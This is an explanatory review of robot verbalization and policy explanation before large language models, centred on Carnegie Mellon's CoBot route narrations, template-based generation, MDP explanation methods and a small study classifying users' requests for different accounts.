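# Robot verbalization and autonomous policy explanation before large language models

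## Describing and explaining robot behaviour: the background

In robot verbalization, a robot converts its own recorded or planned experience into language. In policy explanation, a related task, a program describes the rule that a robot or other automatic controller follows when it picks an action. In 2016 and 2017, Manuela Veloso, Stephanie Rosenthal and their students at Carnegie Mellon University made an office robot narrate its journeys, and Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah wrote software that answered questions about a robot's controller. Large language models did not yet exist, so both groups' systems assembled English from phrases that people had written beforehand.

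Carnegie Mellon's CoBots carried objects and escorted visitors around multi-floor office buildings, and by 2015 the four of them had driven more than 1,000 km autonomously. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) lists questions people had for them, including "Which path did you take?", "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?" Some causes of lateness were not obvious. A CoBot had no hands, so it needed someone to press the lift button. If one robot found a hallway blocked, the scheduling program could send another by a longer route.

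The evidence needed to explain a robot's behaviour was in its logs. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017), a master's thesis from Veloso's group, describes developers searching through accumulated logs to find out what a robot had experienced. An office worker whose parcel was late could hardly do the same to find out why.

### What the robot has on record

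A CoBot's map is a set of points, each with two coordinates, a building and a floor. Each edge between points has a distance and a travel time. People have labelled many of the points with room numbers and types of room (office, kitchen, lift). A route plan consists of a start, a finish and the points in between where the robot turns. The log records what happened when the robot carried out the plan, and the controller is the program that determined what the robot did at each moment.

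A route plan is easy to turn into English. Selvaraj's simplest version alternates distances and turns, beginning "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left", then giving 24.9 metres and another left, and finally 3.62 metres to the destination. This is accurate but nearly useless to anyone who does not know which corridor is 24.9 metres long. A visitor would rather hear room numbers, though a roboticist might prefer exact coordinates. Veloso's group responded with the verbalization space, a set of possible accounts of the same journey from which the listener can choose.

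### States, actions and policies

Explaining why a robot did something requires a few more terms. Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction between two corridors that lead to an office. The short corridor takes 2 minutes if it is clear. If people are in the way, the robot has to turn back, and the whole trip takes 8 minutes. The long corridor always takes 5 minutes. Another robot may have reported a blockage.

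A *state* describes everything about the situation that is relevant to the next choice, which in this example is the robot's position and whether a report has come in. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as taking the short corridor. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a mathematical model that a program can use to work out a good policy. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step (in this example, minus one per minute). "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

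Say the chance of a blockage is 10% without a report and 80% with one. Without a report, the short corridor takes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 minutes on average, which beats 5. With a report it takes 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 minutes, which does not. The best policy at the junction is therefore to go the short way unless there is a report. In general, the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the reward for the policy's action there plus the average value of whatever comes next:

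$$V^\pi(s)=\rho(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s')$$

Here $\rho$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

A policy for two states is easy to read, but realistic problems have thousands or millions of states, and their policies are tables too long for anyone to read through. In the much later paper *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues still find that explaining such systems to non-technical users has lagged behind the systems' spread into transport and healthcare.

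### Description and explanation

A description of a robot's behaviour covers what the robot did, while an explanation also gives the reason. In Selvaraj's example, "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and adding "because it was the shortest path" makes it an explanation.

Describing a robot's behaviour and explaining it require different data. A program can describe a trip from positions and times alone. To explain why the robot at the junction went the long way, the program also needs the blockage report and some record of the comparison between 5 minutes and 6.8 minutes. In *Natural Language Explanations in Human-Collaborative Systems*, Scalise, Rosenthal and Srinivasa (2017) want robots to state their decisions and the reasons for them, especially in applications such as autonomous cars and home care for the elderly.

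Explanations are also harder to check than descriptions. Anyone with the log can verify that the robot took the long corridor. The explanation "because people were blocking the short one" could be wrong even if people were blocking it, if the controller never uses blockage reports and sends the robot the long way every time. Such an explanation lacks *faithfulness*, the usual term for agreement between an explanation and what drove the behaviour.

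Writers at the time used "description" and "explanation" loosely. Selvaraj's thesis has "explanations" in its title, but its route narrations describe the route without giving reasons. The thesis gives reasons only for the output of a neural network that recognises which floor the robot is on from a camera image. A typical explanation begins "I am in floor 6 because I see pot at right bottom" and then lists a sofa in the same place.

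### Sentences with blanks

Selvaraj's program used templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills from data. van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune (2005), in *Real versus Template-Based Natural Language Generation*, give the example of a railway announcement. The program has a record that train 306 leaves Aberdeen at 10:00, and it fills the template "[train] is leaving [town] now" with the names of the train and the town. It can use this template only close to 10:00, because of the word "now", and needs other templates for past or future departures. Templates can describe a robot's route in the same way, with blanks for the direction of a turn and the nearest room.

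Template-based text generation was ordinary technology in the mid-1990s. In *NLG vs. Templates*, Reiter guessed that thousands if not millions of programs in everyday use produced text automatically, and that probably fewer than ten of them used the linguistic methods that researchers studied. Van Deemter and colleagues thought templates' reputation for crudeness was undeserved, since newer template systems could choose pronouns by rule and make verbs agree with their subjects.

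Templates were an easy choice for describing a robot's behaviour in 2016. The data already came as numbers and labels, and an account of a route needs few kinds of sentence. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) recommends templates for small domains like this one, with little variation, where the designer wants full control over the output.

Neural networks that learned to write from examples were the obvious alternative to templates, but they were not yet dependable. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) compared 62 systems from 17 institutions on a shared task of putting structured data into words. A neural system won, and neural systems generally scored well for naturalness, but those without an extra mechanism to control meaning often failed to express the data correctly. *An evaluation of template and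 ML-based generation of user-readable text* (2021) reports that, according to earlier studies, template systems beat some learned ones because they made fewer grammatical errors, did not repeat themselves endlessly, and did not drop or invent content. It also notes that the ten best systems in the 2019 comparison by automatic scores all learned from data. The case for templates therefore rested on reliability rather than fluency, since inventing a corridor is a worse fault in a robot's description than stiff wording.

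The price was labour. Somebody had to write the sentences and label the map, and Selvaraj concedes that hand-labelling would not scale to large or changing buildings. (The floor-recognising network was a first attempt to automate part of it.)

### Soccer commentators and direction-givers

Programs had been narrating robots for nearly two decades by then, mostly at soccer matches. RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition, has a league played entirely in simulation, and the simulator transmits the positions of the players and the ball throughout the game. *Three RoboCup Simulation League Commentator Systems* (Andre, Herzog and colleagues, 2000) presents three programs that turned this data into live spoken commentary.

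In *Rocco*, Voelz, André and colleagues describe a program of the same name that generated soccer commentary. It had about 15 event definitions. A pass into the penalty area, for example, required that one player had the ball and kicked it, that the ball moved in a constant direction from outside the area to inside, and that a second player then had it, with nobody in possession in between. For each event, the program chose among templates, drawing on about 300 text fragments that the team had transcribed from about 12 hours of soccer broadcasts. Each template had scores for its length and for how informative it was, and Rocco penalized long templates when play was fast.

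*Multi-Agent Explanation Strategies in Real-Time Domains* describes MIKE, a program that divided football commentary between an announcer and an expert. Tanaka-Ishii and Frank modelled the two roles on Japanese television's coverage of the first half of the 1998 World Cup final, in which 82% of the announcer's comments were about events on the pitch and 77% of the expert's were about the general state of play. MIKE chose which of them spoke partly by using an importance score, recomputed every tenth of a second. Veloso's group later had two humanoid robots commentate from the touchline at RoboCup 2006, years before its work on narrating CoBot's routes. In *A Team of Humanoid Game Commentators*, Veloso, Armstrong-Crews and colleagues (2008) explain that each phrase became less likely to be chosen after it was used, so that the audience would not keep hearing the same one.

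Rocco and MIKE varied both the length and depth of their summaries, so Selvaraj's criticism that this tradition varied neither is a little unfair to them. However, the pace of the match determined how much they said, and listeners could not ask for more or less. Both systems also described behaviour they did not produce. Some of MIKE's 145 inference rules linked one observation to another as its reason, but MIKE inferred these reasons from the game data, without input from the programs that controlled the players.

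Navigation software and direction-giving robots came closer to what CoBot needed because they put a planned route into words. According to Selvaraj, they were designed to give everyone the same clear instructions, whereas people adapt their directions to whoever is asking. A field trial of a direction-giving robot by Bohus, Saw and Horvitz had suggested varying the level of detail along the route.

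### Explaining one decision at a time

Research on MDPs had meanwhile produced explanations that gave reasons taken from the model that made the choice. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) describes a training program for power-station operators. An MDP policy supplied the right action in a simulated emergency, and a trainee who made a mistake saw that action with a reason for it. At first a human expert wrote the reasons. They seemed to help. In a trial with only 10 people, those who got explanations did significantly better later. But writing the reasons was slow, so the team looked for a way to generate them automatically.

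The expert always began from the single variable that mattered most at that moment. A program can look for this "relevant variable" by changing one variable at a time, holding the rest of the state fixed, and finding which one changes the state's value the most. An alternative rule measures how much the best action changes instead. Over 30 sample states, the results agreed strongly with the expert's choices, and the rule based on value did better.

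In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues filled a template with the relevant variable and facts from a database about the plant. Their program gave less experienced trainees more detail. If the explanation involved the feed-water valve, an intermediate trainee also got information about control valves, and a novice got both that and information about valves in general.

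A single variable may leave out part of the reason, however, and Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, asked how much an explanation has to include before it justifies the action. They rewrote the value of a policy as a sum over situations, each term being the expected number of visits to a situation ($\lambda_i$) times the reward there ($r_i$). An explanation mentions only some of the terms. For all the others, Khan and colleagues assume the lowest reward possible, $r_{\min}$:

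$$V_{\text{MSE}}=\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i r_i+\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i r_{\min}$$

The program sorts the terms by how much each contributes above that minimum and adds them one at a time. It stops at the smallest $k$ for which $V_{\text{MSE}}$ exceeds the value of every other action. The recommended action is then the best choice even if every omitted term takes its minimum value.

An explanation usually needed only a few terms. In a model that advised students on courses, one term was enough in 134 of 182 starting states and two in the rest. A model that prompted people with dementia through handwashing never needed more than 6 of its 19 terms. One explanation told a student to take two particular courses because this would lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The program used that wording whenever the recommended action was highest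 by less than a factor of two, so a reader could not tell a clear lead from a tie, even though the underlying numbers showed the difference.

Khan and colleagues showed each of 37 students three such explanations, along with two by human advisors. In 59% of the 111 responses, the student understood the program's explanation without further information, and many who wanted more asked for the figures for other actions. Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of them. When asked which explanations were most convincing, 11% of the students chose the program's alone, 32% chose the advisors' alone and 57% chose the two together.

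Both MDP programs explained one state at a time, though the course model had 117.4 million states. A student could learn why two courses were best this term and, after a later extension, why they were better than another pair. Users could not ask when, in general, the program recommends a given course, or when an operator should close the feed-water valve. To answer that kind of question, a program has to find a short English phrase that fits all the states in a region and none outside it.

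## CoBot: narrating a route at a chosen level of detail

Elizalde's and Khan's programs gave reasons for single decisions. Veloso's group took on a simpler job, describing a whole journey, and concentrated on letting the listener choose how much to hear and in what terms. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, had other listeners in mind besides developers and office workers: someone walking beside the robot, for example, might ask about its speed and distance. Earlier research had found that people want different kinds and amounts of detail, but Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no system that measured those differences and varied its accounts to match. (Elizalde's training program, which gave novices more background than intermediate trainees, is at least a partial exception.)

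### The map and the route plan

CoBot's map is written $M=\langle P,E\rangle$, where $P$ is a set of points $p=(x,y,b,z)$ and $E$ is a set of edges $e=\langle p_1,p_2,d,t\rangle$. The map covered three buildings connected by bridges. Each floor had its own coordinate system, and lifts and bridges linked the floors so that one route could cross several.

The labelled points, or landmarks, have names such as Office-3201 and Kitchen-71. A corridor is a list of points. For example, the 7400 corridor contains offices 7401, 7402, 7404 and so on. A point may belong to no corridor if it is in an open area, or to two if it is where hallways cross.

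The paper's main example of a route plan is a trip from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. CoBot goes down the 3200 corridor, turns right to the lift, rides up, crosses a bridge, turns left at the kitchen, follows the 7400 corridor and takes the first right to the office.

Rosenthal and colleagues treat planned and completed routes alike, so the same method can produce directions in the future tense before the robot moves or a narrative in the past tense afterwards. However, the algorithm's only inputs are a route, the listener's preference and the map, with no record of what went wrong on the way. If CoBot waited ten minutes for someone to press the lift button, an account in terms of rooms and corridors would not mention the wait. An account with measured times would show the delay but would not tell the office worker why the parcel was late.

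### Abstraction, locality and specificity

Abstraction sets the vocabulary, and it has four levels:

- Level 1 uses the robot's own coordinates. An account at this level, from a later demonstration by Veloso's group, includes "Start point is (-1.36, 31.22) on floor GHC7".
- Level 2 uses distances, times and the angles of turns.
- Level 3 replaces the angles with left turns, right turns and straight segments.
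- Level 4 uses the labels on the map: rooms, corridors and bridges.

Locality sets which part of the route the account covers. The listener can ask for the whole route (the "global environment"), a region (one building or one floor), or the surroundings of a landmark, such as everything within a fixed distance of the eighth-floor kitchen.

Specificity sets how finely the program divides that part of the route. A general picture treats it as a single segment. A summary has one segment for each floor of each building, and a detailed narrative covers every edge.

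Four levels of abstraction, three of locality and three of specificity make 36 combinations. For the whole route, the combinations of abstraction and specificity give the listener this information:

| | General picture | Summary | Detailed narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Start and finish points | Start and finish points on each floor | Start and finish points, plus the time for each edge |
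| Level 2 | Total distance and time | Distance and time on each floor | Angle of each turn, plus distance and time for each edge |
| Level 3 | Total distance and time | Distance and angles on each floor | Direction of each turn, plus distance for each edge |
| Level 4 | First and last landmarks | First and last landmarks on each floor | All landmarks on the route |

When the listener asks for a smaller part of the route, the program computes the same information for that part alone. Levels 2 and 3 have the same content in the general picture, so the 36 combinations produce at most 33 different kinds of account.

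### From a preference to a narrative

Rosenthal and colleagues call their method the Variable Verbalization algorithm. Suppose a researcher asks for an account of the trip to office 7416 with these settings: Level 4, the global environment, and a detailed narrative.

The program first chooses a vocabulary. For Level 4, this is the long list of rooms, room types, corridors and bridges. The other levels use much smaller vocabularies, with little beyond points, degrees, metres and kinds of turn. The program then annotates the route by labelling its points. On this route, the starting point is labelled Office-3201, the points leading to the lift are labelled Corridor-3200, and the lift has one label on the third floor and another on the seventh.

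Next, the program discards any part of the route that the listener did not ask about. The researcher asked for everything, so it keeps the whole route. It then divides the route into segments, which for this preference means merging points with the same label, and is left with seven. For each segment it picks the matching template and fills in the blank:

| Segment | Template | Result |
|---|---|---|
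| Office 3201 | I started from [start] | "I started from office 3201" |
| 3200 corridor | I went through/took the [corridor or bridge] | "I went through the 3200 corridor" |
| Lift | I took the elevator and went to the [floor] | "I took the elevator and went to the seventh floor" |
| Seventh-floor bridge | Same as for a corridor | "I took the 7th floor bridge" |
| Kitchen | I visited/passed the [room] | "I passed the kitchen" |
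| 7400 corridor | Same as for the bridge | "I went through the 7400 corridor" |
| Office 7416 | I reached [finish] | "I reached office 7416" |

Where a template offers two verbs, the program picks one at random to avoid repetition, much as the humanoid soccer commentators varied their phrases. Finally, it joins the sentences with "then" to form a 47-word narrative. This names the places along the way but leaves out the turns, including the left turn at the kitchen.

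Someone who accompanied CoBot might only want to know how far they had walked on the seventh floor. The preference is then Level 2, the region "Gates 7th floor" (Gates is the building) and a general picture. This time the program annotates the edges with distances. It drops every point on the third floor, which gives the route a new start on the seventh, and treats the rest as one segment. After adding up the distances and times, it needs only one template:

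> I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor.

The listener can work out from this sentence that CoBot averaged about 0.75 metres per second. It also shows that a brief account can be precise, since it leaves out nearly everything about the trip but gives the distance to the nearest centimetre.

### A test on 24 routes

To test the algorithm, Rosenthal and colleagues randomly generated 12 multi-floor and 12 single-floor routes in the Gates building. They produced all 36 accounts of each route, 864 in total, and counted the words and numbers in them.

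Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the level of abstraction. Summaries averaged 14 to 21 words and general pictures 10 to 18. Accounts that covered only a region or the surroundings of a landmark were shorter but followed the same pattern. Most Level 4 accounts contained no numbers, but the detailed narratives included office numbers.

Summaries were barely longer than general pictures on average because half of the test routes stayed on one floor. A summary has one phrase per floor, so on those routes it has only one, the same as a general picture. The averages therefore understate the difference on multi-floor routes. The two ranges are three or four words apart at either end. If the accounts are identical on single-floor routes, the gap on multi-floor routes should be about twice that, or six to eight words.

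A summary of a multi-floor route also has a single phrase if the listener asks about only one floor or the surroundings of one landmark, because only one floor is left to summarize. A summary is a middle level of detail only when the account covers several floors.

Rosenthal and colleagues set out to check whether the settings change the text, and the experiment shows that they do. Much of this change was inevitable, since the program uses one segment for a general picture and many for a detailed narrative. Word counts don't measure accuracy, because a program that always named the wrong corridor would produce the same counts.

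More importantly, the experiment had no participants, so it did not test whether visitors understand CoBot better after a summary, a detailed narrative, or no narrative. Rosenthal and colleagues considered the need for such accounts already well documented. They suggested that researchers tend to want every detail of the whole route, while other people may want only a general picture of what happened near their own offices. They left studying individual preferences to future work.

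### How independent are the dimensions?

Rosenthal and colleagues describe abstraction, locality and specificity as orthogonal, which is true in the sense that a listener can ask for any combination of levels. It would be more useful if each setting also changed only one property of the account, but their own results suggest that this isn't the case.

The length of an account depends on its vocabulary as well as its specificity. The CoBot paper defines specificity as the number of concepts or words in an account, so it should determine length. But Level 4 summaries and general pictures were longer than those at Levels 2 and 3, because names of landmarks take more words than distances and times. Among detailed narratives, the longest average was nearly double the shortest. The longest general pictures, at 18 words, were longer than the shortest summaries, at 14, so vocabulary can outweigh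 a step in specificity.

More abstract wording can make a text shorter or longer. *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue* (2018) compares two ways of giving a robot nearly the same instruction. "Take pictures in all four directions" has six words, while a version that lists the directions one at a time, but omits west, has 16. The higher-level instruction is shorter because one phrase replaces several steps. In CoBot's brief accounts, the higher-level version is longer because a landmark's name replaces only a number or two.

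Abstraction also changes which facts the listener gets, and this seems a more serious problem than length. A general picture gives the start and finish at Level 1, but the distance and time at Level 2. Someone who asks for less technical wording than coordinates therefore learns how long the trip was, but not where it began. A detailed narrative gives the turns at Level 3 and the landmarks at Level 4, so none of the 36 settings can produce "I turned left at the kitchen", a phrasing many people would use.

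This is odd given the research that Rosenthal and colleagues cite to support their design. They report that Bohus, Saw and Horvitz recommended combining landmarks with more concrete details and varying the level of detail along the route. The verbalization space does neither, because it applies one level of abstraction and one level of specificity to the whole account. A template with blanks for both a turn and a landmark would not be hard to write, but the listener would then need a way to ask for two vocabularies at once.

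Listeners may not distinguish the dimensions either. When Veloso's group later let people request changes in their own words, one participant who was supposed to ask for a shorter account said "Tell me about your whole path", which concerns locality.

Some later designs control length and precision with one setting. In *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025), that setting is "verbosity". At the low level the robot's explanations are short and possibly ambiguous, and at the high level they are precise and detailed. A separate setting determines whether the robot justifies its action. The CoBot space has no such setting because its accounts don't include reasons.

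Rosenthal and colleagues expected their approach to work beyond offices. A self-driving car, for example, could use buildings, roads and street signs as landmarks. Zhu, Perera and colleagues applied robot narration to a humanoid robot's work in a kitchen in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) extended the verbalization space from navigation to task plans and added causal explanations. In a survey, users could read the descriptions and found the explanations helpful in answering questions about the plan. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024), a large language model writes the narration.

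### Labelling the map automatically

Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal (2018) acknowledge in *Classifier Labels as Language Grounding for Explanations* that the 2016 method "requires predefined dictionaries mapping states to language". The trip to office 7416 alone needs labels for two offices, two corridors, a bridge, a kitchen and a lift.

In his thesis, Selvaraj proposes labeling the robot's data automatically. A program could compare CoBot's speed with a threshold calculated from earlier trips and label each moment "fast" or "slow". It could also label part of the path "crowded" based on the number of people CoBot detects there. These labels would save work and add events from the actual journey, which a route plan does not contain.

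Selvaraj's demonstration used a different label, the floor CoBot reached when it left the lift. CoBot had relied on people nearby to tell it whether it was on the right floor. In the new system, it photographs the scene outside the lift, and the floor-recognising network classifies the picture as one of six floors. If the floor is wrong, CoBot can get back into the lift and try again.

Selvaraj had only three training images for each floor, 18 in all, plus two more per floor for checking the network during development. With so few examples, a large network can easily memorize the images instead of learning what distinguishes the floors. To reduce that risk, he started seven of the network's nine layers from a network that had already learned to recognize places. He also used a "Siamese" design, which compares images with one another during training. The network learns to name the floor and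 also to represent images of the same floor similarly and images of different floors differently.

The test set consisted of five new images per floor, which CoBot collected while carrying out tasks, and the network classified all 30 correctly. Even if the images were independent samples, a perfect score on so few would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. The test images were also taken at a similar time of day and in a similar setting to the training images, and Selvaraj ignored the effects of people moving around. He attributes the result partly to these similarities, and lists changes in lighting and the presence of people as problems for future work.

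The classifier saves very little of the labelling work. In the narrative of the trip to office 7416, it could supply the words "seventh floor", but people would still have to label the offices, corridors, bridge and kitchen. Somebody also has to photograph each floor and record which floor it is. To add another floor, Selvaraj would have to retrain the network with a larger final layer.

Selvaraj came closer to avoiding hand-made labels when he generated reasons for the classifier's answers, such as the pot and sofa on floor 6. The object names came from YOLO9000, an object detector that other researchers had already trained. His program calculates how sensitive the classifier's confidence is to each pixel and keeps the most influential half of the image. It then selects the objects that lie mostly within that half and also appeared in the training images for the same floor, and puts their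 names and positions into a template.

This still required some manual work. Outside the lift on floor 3, for example, the detector reported an electric refrigerator, and Selvaraj had to write a list of labels for the program to ignore. The detector also found no objects in two test images of floor 7, so the program could give no reason even though the classifier had identified the floor correctly. The reasons it did give are only partly tied to what drove the classification. The sensitivity calculation shows that the pixels around a sofa mattered, but the classifier might have been responding to the wall behind it.

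Automatic labels also introduce a new kind of error. CoBot's templates use whatever label they are given, so if the classifier mistook the sixth floor for the seventh, the robot would say it "took the elevator and went to the seventh floor" in the same words as in a correct report.

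## CoBot in dialogue: asking for a different account of the same route

Office workers would not ask CoBot for "Level 4, global environment, detailed narrative". In *Dynamic generation and refinement of robot verbalization*, Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016) set out to translate ordinary requests into those settings and to let people ask for a different account after hearing the first.

In one example, someone tells CoBot, "Please, tell me exactly your experience for your whole path to get here." The word "exactly" indicates a detailed narrative, and "whole path" indicates the global environment. The request doesn't mention abstraction, so the robot uses a high level by default. If the person then asks only about what happened near the lift, the robot narrows the locality and keeps the same levels of detail and abstraction.

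In *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions*, Marquart (2016) quotes Veloso as wanting "a random person who meets a robot" to be able to ask it things in natural language. Such a person has never heard of the verbalization space, so the robot has to work out the settings from the person's words.

### Collecting 2,400 requests

Perera and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant imagined that CoBot had just arrived at their office and typed a request for an account of its path. The survey then showed an example of such an account, and the participant typed a second request for a different kind of account. Each participant did this 12 times, writing 24 sentences, for a total of 2,400.

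The survey didn't mention verbalization or its dimensions. Instead, each opening prompt described one end of one dimension and asked how the participant would request it:

| Dimension | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | An "easy to read recount" | A recount "in terms of what the robot computes" |
| Specificity | "thoroughly recount its path" | "briefly recount its path" |
| Locality | "focus its recounting of the path near the elevator" | "recount each part of its entire path" |

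For the follow-up prompt, participants had to ask for an account at the opposite end of the dimension, such as a briefer version after a thorough one. Each participant went through the six opening prompts twice, so each end of each dimension should have 400 sentences.

With this design, a program could give every sentence the label of the prompt that had elicited it, so nobody had to read the sentences and decide what they meant, which can be hard. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots, also from 100 people, and sorted them by hand into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person relabelled 96 of the questions and agreed with the original labels on 79% of them. One participant had written "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks", which could be a question about the robot's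 abilities or about the forks. Wachowiak and colleagues concluded that only the person who wrote such a question could settle what it meant.

In CoBot's survey there was no such doubt about what participants were supposed to want, but their sentences didn't always express it. One published sample, "How did you get here?", would fit any of the six labels but has only one. Another asks for a "summary of statistics" about the time CoBot took in each segment, so it concerns both the vocabulary and the amount of detail. No program could recover the official label of every sentence like these, so some of the errors below come from the data.

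The prompts may also have made the task easier than it would be in an office. Perera and colleagues write that they did not prime participants to use particular wording, and they did keep their technical terms out of the survey. But someone who had just read "thoroughly recount its path" had already seen the word "thoroughly", whereas a visitor in a corridor would have to choose the words without a prompt.

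### From words to one of six labels

Choosing a label for a sentence is a standard problem called text classification. Perera and colleagues tried two methods. One was Naive Bayes, which counts how often each word occurs under each label and then picks the label $c$ that makes the words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ of a new sentence most probable:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\;P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid c)$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that "exactly" appeared in 40 of the 400 requests for a thorough account and in 4 of the 400 for an easy one. That word alone would make "thorough" ten times as likely as "easy". The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent once the label is fixed. It also ignores their order.

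The other method learns a weight for each word under each label and adds the weights up. (The paper calls it linear regression in some places and logistic regression in others. Logistic regression is the usual choice for picking a label.)

| Method | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Whole corpus (best result) | 73.37% |
| Naive Bayes | Single words | 72.11% |
| Naive Bayes | Single words in dictionary form ("took" becomes "take") | 71.35% |
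| Naive Bayes | Pairs of adjacent words | 69% |

Random guessing among six equally common labels would be right about 17% of the time, so all of these results are well above chance. Pairs of words carry more information than single words, but most pairs are rare in a corpus of this size, so the program has too few examples of each to learn from. Accuracy rose as Perera and colleagues added participants, which they took as a sign that the vocabulary, though diverse, converged on a manageable set of keywords.

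They measured accuracy on data left out of training, but didn't specify whether they left out single sentences or whole participants. The difference matters because each participant answered every prompt more than once. If they left out single sentences, the training data usually included the same person's other answers to the same prompt, and 73% would overestimate the program's accuracy for a new person.

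The six labels also represent the 36 combinations in the verbalization space only coarsely. They cover only the ends of each dimension, so a participant's request for "a little more detail" gets the same label as a request for everything. The classifier gives each sentence a single label, but the request for an exact account of the whole path needs two.

### Three requests about one trip

Perera and colleagues demonstrated the system with a short conversation in which a Naive Bayes classifier labeled the user's requests based on single words. The user first asks CoBot to say exactly how it got there. The classifier labels this request "detailed narrative", and CoBot describes its route from office 7717 to office 7501, with the time for each stretch between them: 28 seconds by office 7416, 42 seconds in the 7400 corridor and 28 seconds by an open area.

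The user then wants to hear only about the open area. This time the label is for a single location, and CoBot replies that near open area 730 it started from office 7407 and went through the 7400 corridor. (The reply also contains "on floor" with no number after it, presumably because the program left a blank unfilled.) Finally, the user asks, "Can you rephrase in terms of what you computed?" The label is now Level 1 abstraction, and CoBot describes the same stretch in coordinates.

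Each request changes one setting and keeps the rest, so the last account is still about the open area even though the user doesn't mention it again. This is better than filling in all three settings from scratch each time. However, the label for a single location doesn't include the location's name, so finding "the open area" in the sentence takes a separate step.

The answers are less impressive than the mechanism. Someone who asks about the open area learns which office and corridor were nearby but not what CoBot did in that area, and no longer gets the 28-second figure included in the longer account. The final request also repeats the survey's wording for low abstraction almost exactly, so it was easy to classify.

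### A trial with seven people

For a harder test, seven people talked to CoBot itself. Each of them received an account of a path at a randomly chosen point in the verbalization space, along with an instruction to move it in a particular direction along one dimension. They made up a sentence to do this, CoBot produced a new account, and they judged whether it matched what they had expected. Each participant did this three times for each of four paths, making 84 exchanges:

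| | Match | Almost a match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 32 | 6 | 8 | 46 |
| Incorrect label | 8 | 6 | 24 | 38 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 32 | 84 |

The classifier chose the correct label in 46 of 84 cases (54.76%). At its survey accuracy, it would have chosen correctly in about 62. Perera and colleagues attribute the result to limited training data, and the survey's helpful prompts may also partly explain the difference. The researchers had explained the three dimensions to these participants beforehand, so they were not typical of people who happen to meet a robot.

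Perera and colleagues report a higher headline figure, saying that the dialogue provided a correct account in 64.28% of cases, or 54 out of 84. They count all 46 exchanges in which the label was right, including 8 in which the user said that the account did not match, plus 8 in which the label was wrong but the user was satisfied. If success means that users got what they expected, the figure is 40 out of 84, or 47.6%. Counting every "almost" as a success raises it to only 52, or 61.9%.

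The 54 is more defensible as a count of sentences classified correctly than as a count of people who got the account they wanted. Perera and colleagues found that the 8 satisfied users with "incorrect" labels had confused the dimensions. One of them asked about the "whole path" instead of requesting a shorter account. The classifier correctly treated this as a request about locality, and CoBot extended its account from the area around a lift to the entire route, which satisfied the user. If all 8 cases were like this one, the classifier interpreted 54 sentences correctly, and the mistake in those 8 was in following the instructions.

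The confusion is understandable, since a general description of a journey naturally covers the whole journey. At least some users confused specificity with locality minutes after hearing both explained, and people given no explanation seem unlikely to do better. The evidence is thin, since the paper describes only one such exchange in any detail, but it suggests that the dimensions are more useful for building accounts than for understanding how people ask for them.

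In the 8 exchanges where the label was correct but the user was dissatisfied, the fault lies in the account or in what the user expected of it. Some changes of setting make little or no difference to the text, such as a switch from a summary to a general picture on a single-floor route. This may explain the dissatisfaction, but Perera and colleagues don't analyse these cases.

### Can users correct a wrong guess?

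Perera and colleagues argue that an accuracy of 73% "should not be considered a problem", because a user who gets the wrong kind of account can ask again. The argument has some merit, since a user whose request is mislabeled still gets a true description, though at the wrong length or of the wrong part of the route, and loses a few seconds.

Repeating a misclassified request does not help, because the trained classifier gives the same sentence the same label every time. The user has to find different words without knowing which ones matter. Attempts are therefore not independent. If they were, and each had a 55% chance of getting the right label, 80% of users would succeed within two attempts and 91% within three. A wrong label can also change a setting that the user was happy with. Someone who asks for a shorter account of the whole route and gets a detailed one of the area around the lift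 then has two things to correct.

In the trial, Perera and colleagues scored each of the 84 requests once, and they don't report how often a user who got the wrong account went on to get the right one. The demonstration shows that a user can move through the space in several steps when every request is labeled correctly, but it doesn't show what happens when one is mislabeled.

Later work did little to fill this gap. Zhu and colleagues, including Perera and Veloso, cited the method in 2017 but set the preferences by hand in their kitchen examples and left inferring them from dialogue to future research. Language models have made such requests much easier to handle, yet *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) tested only one, "Make the explanation shorter", using automatic text measures and no users.

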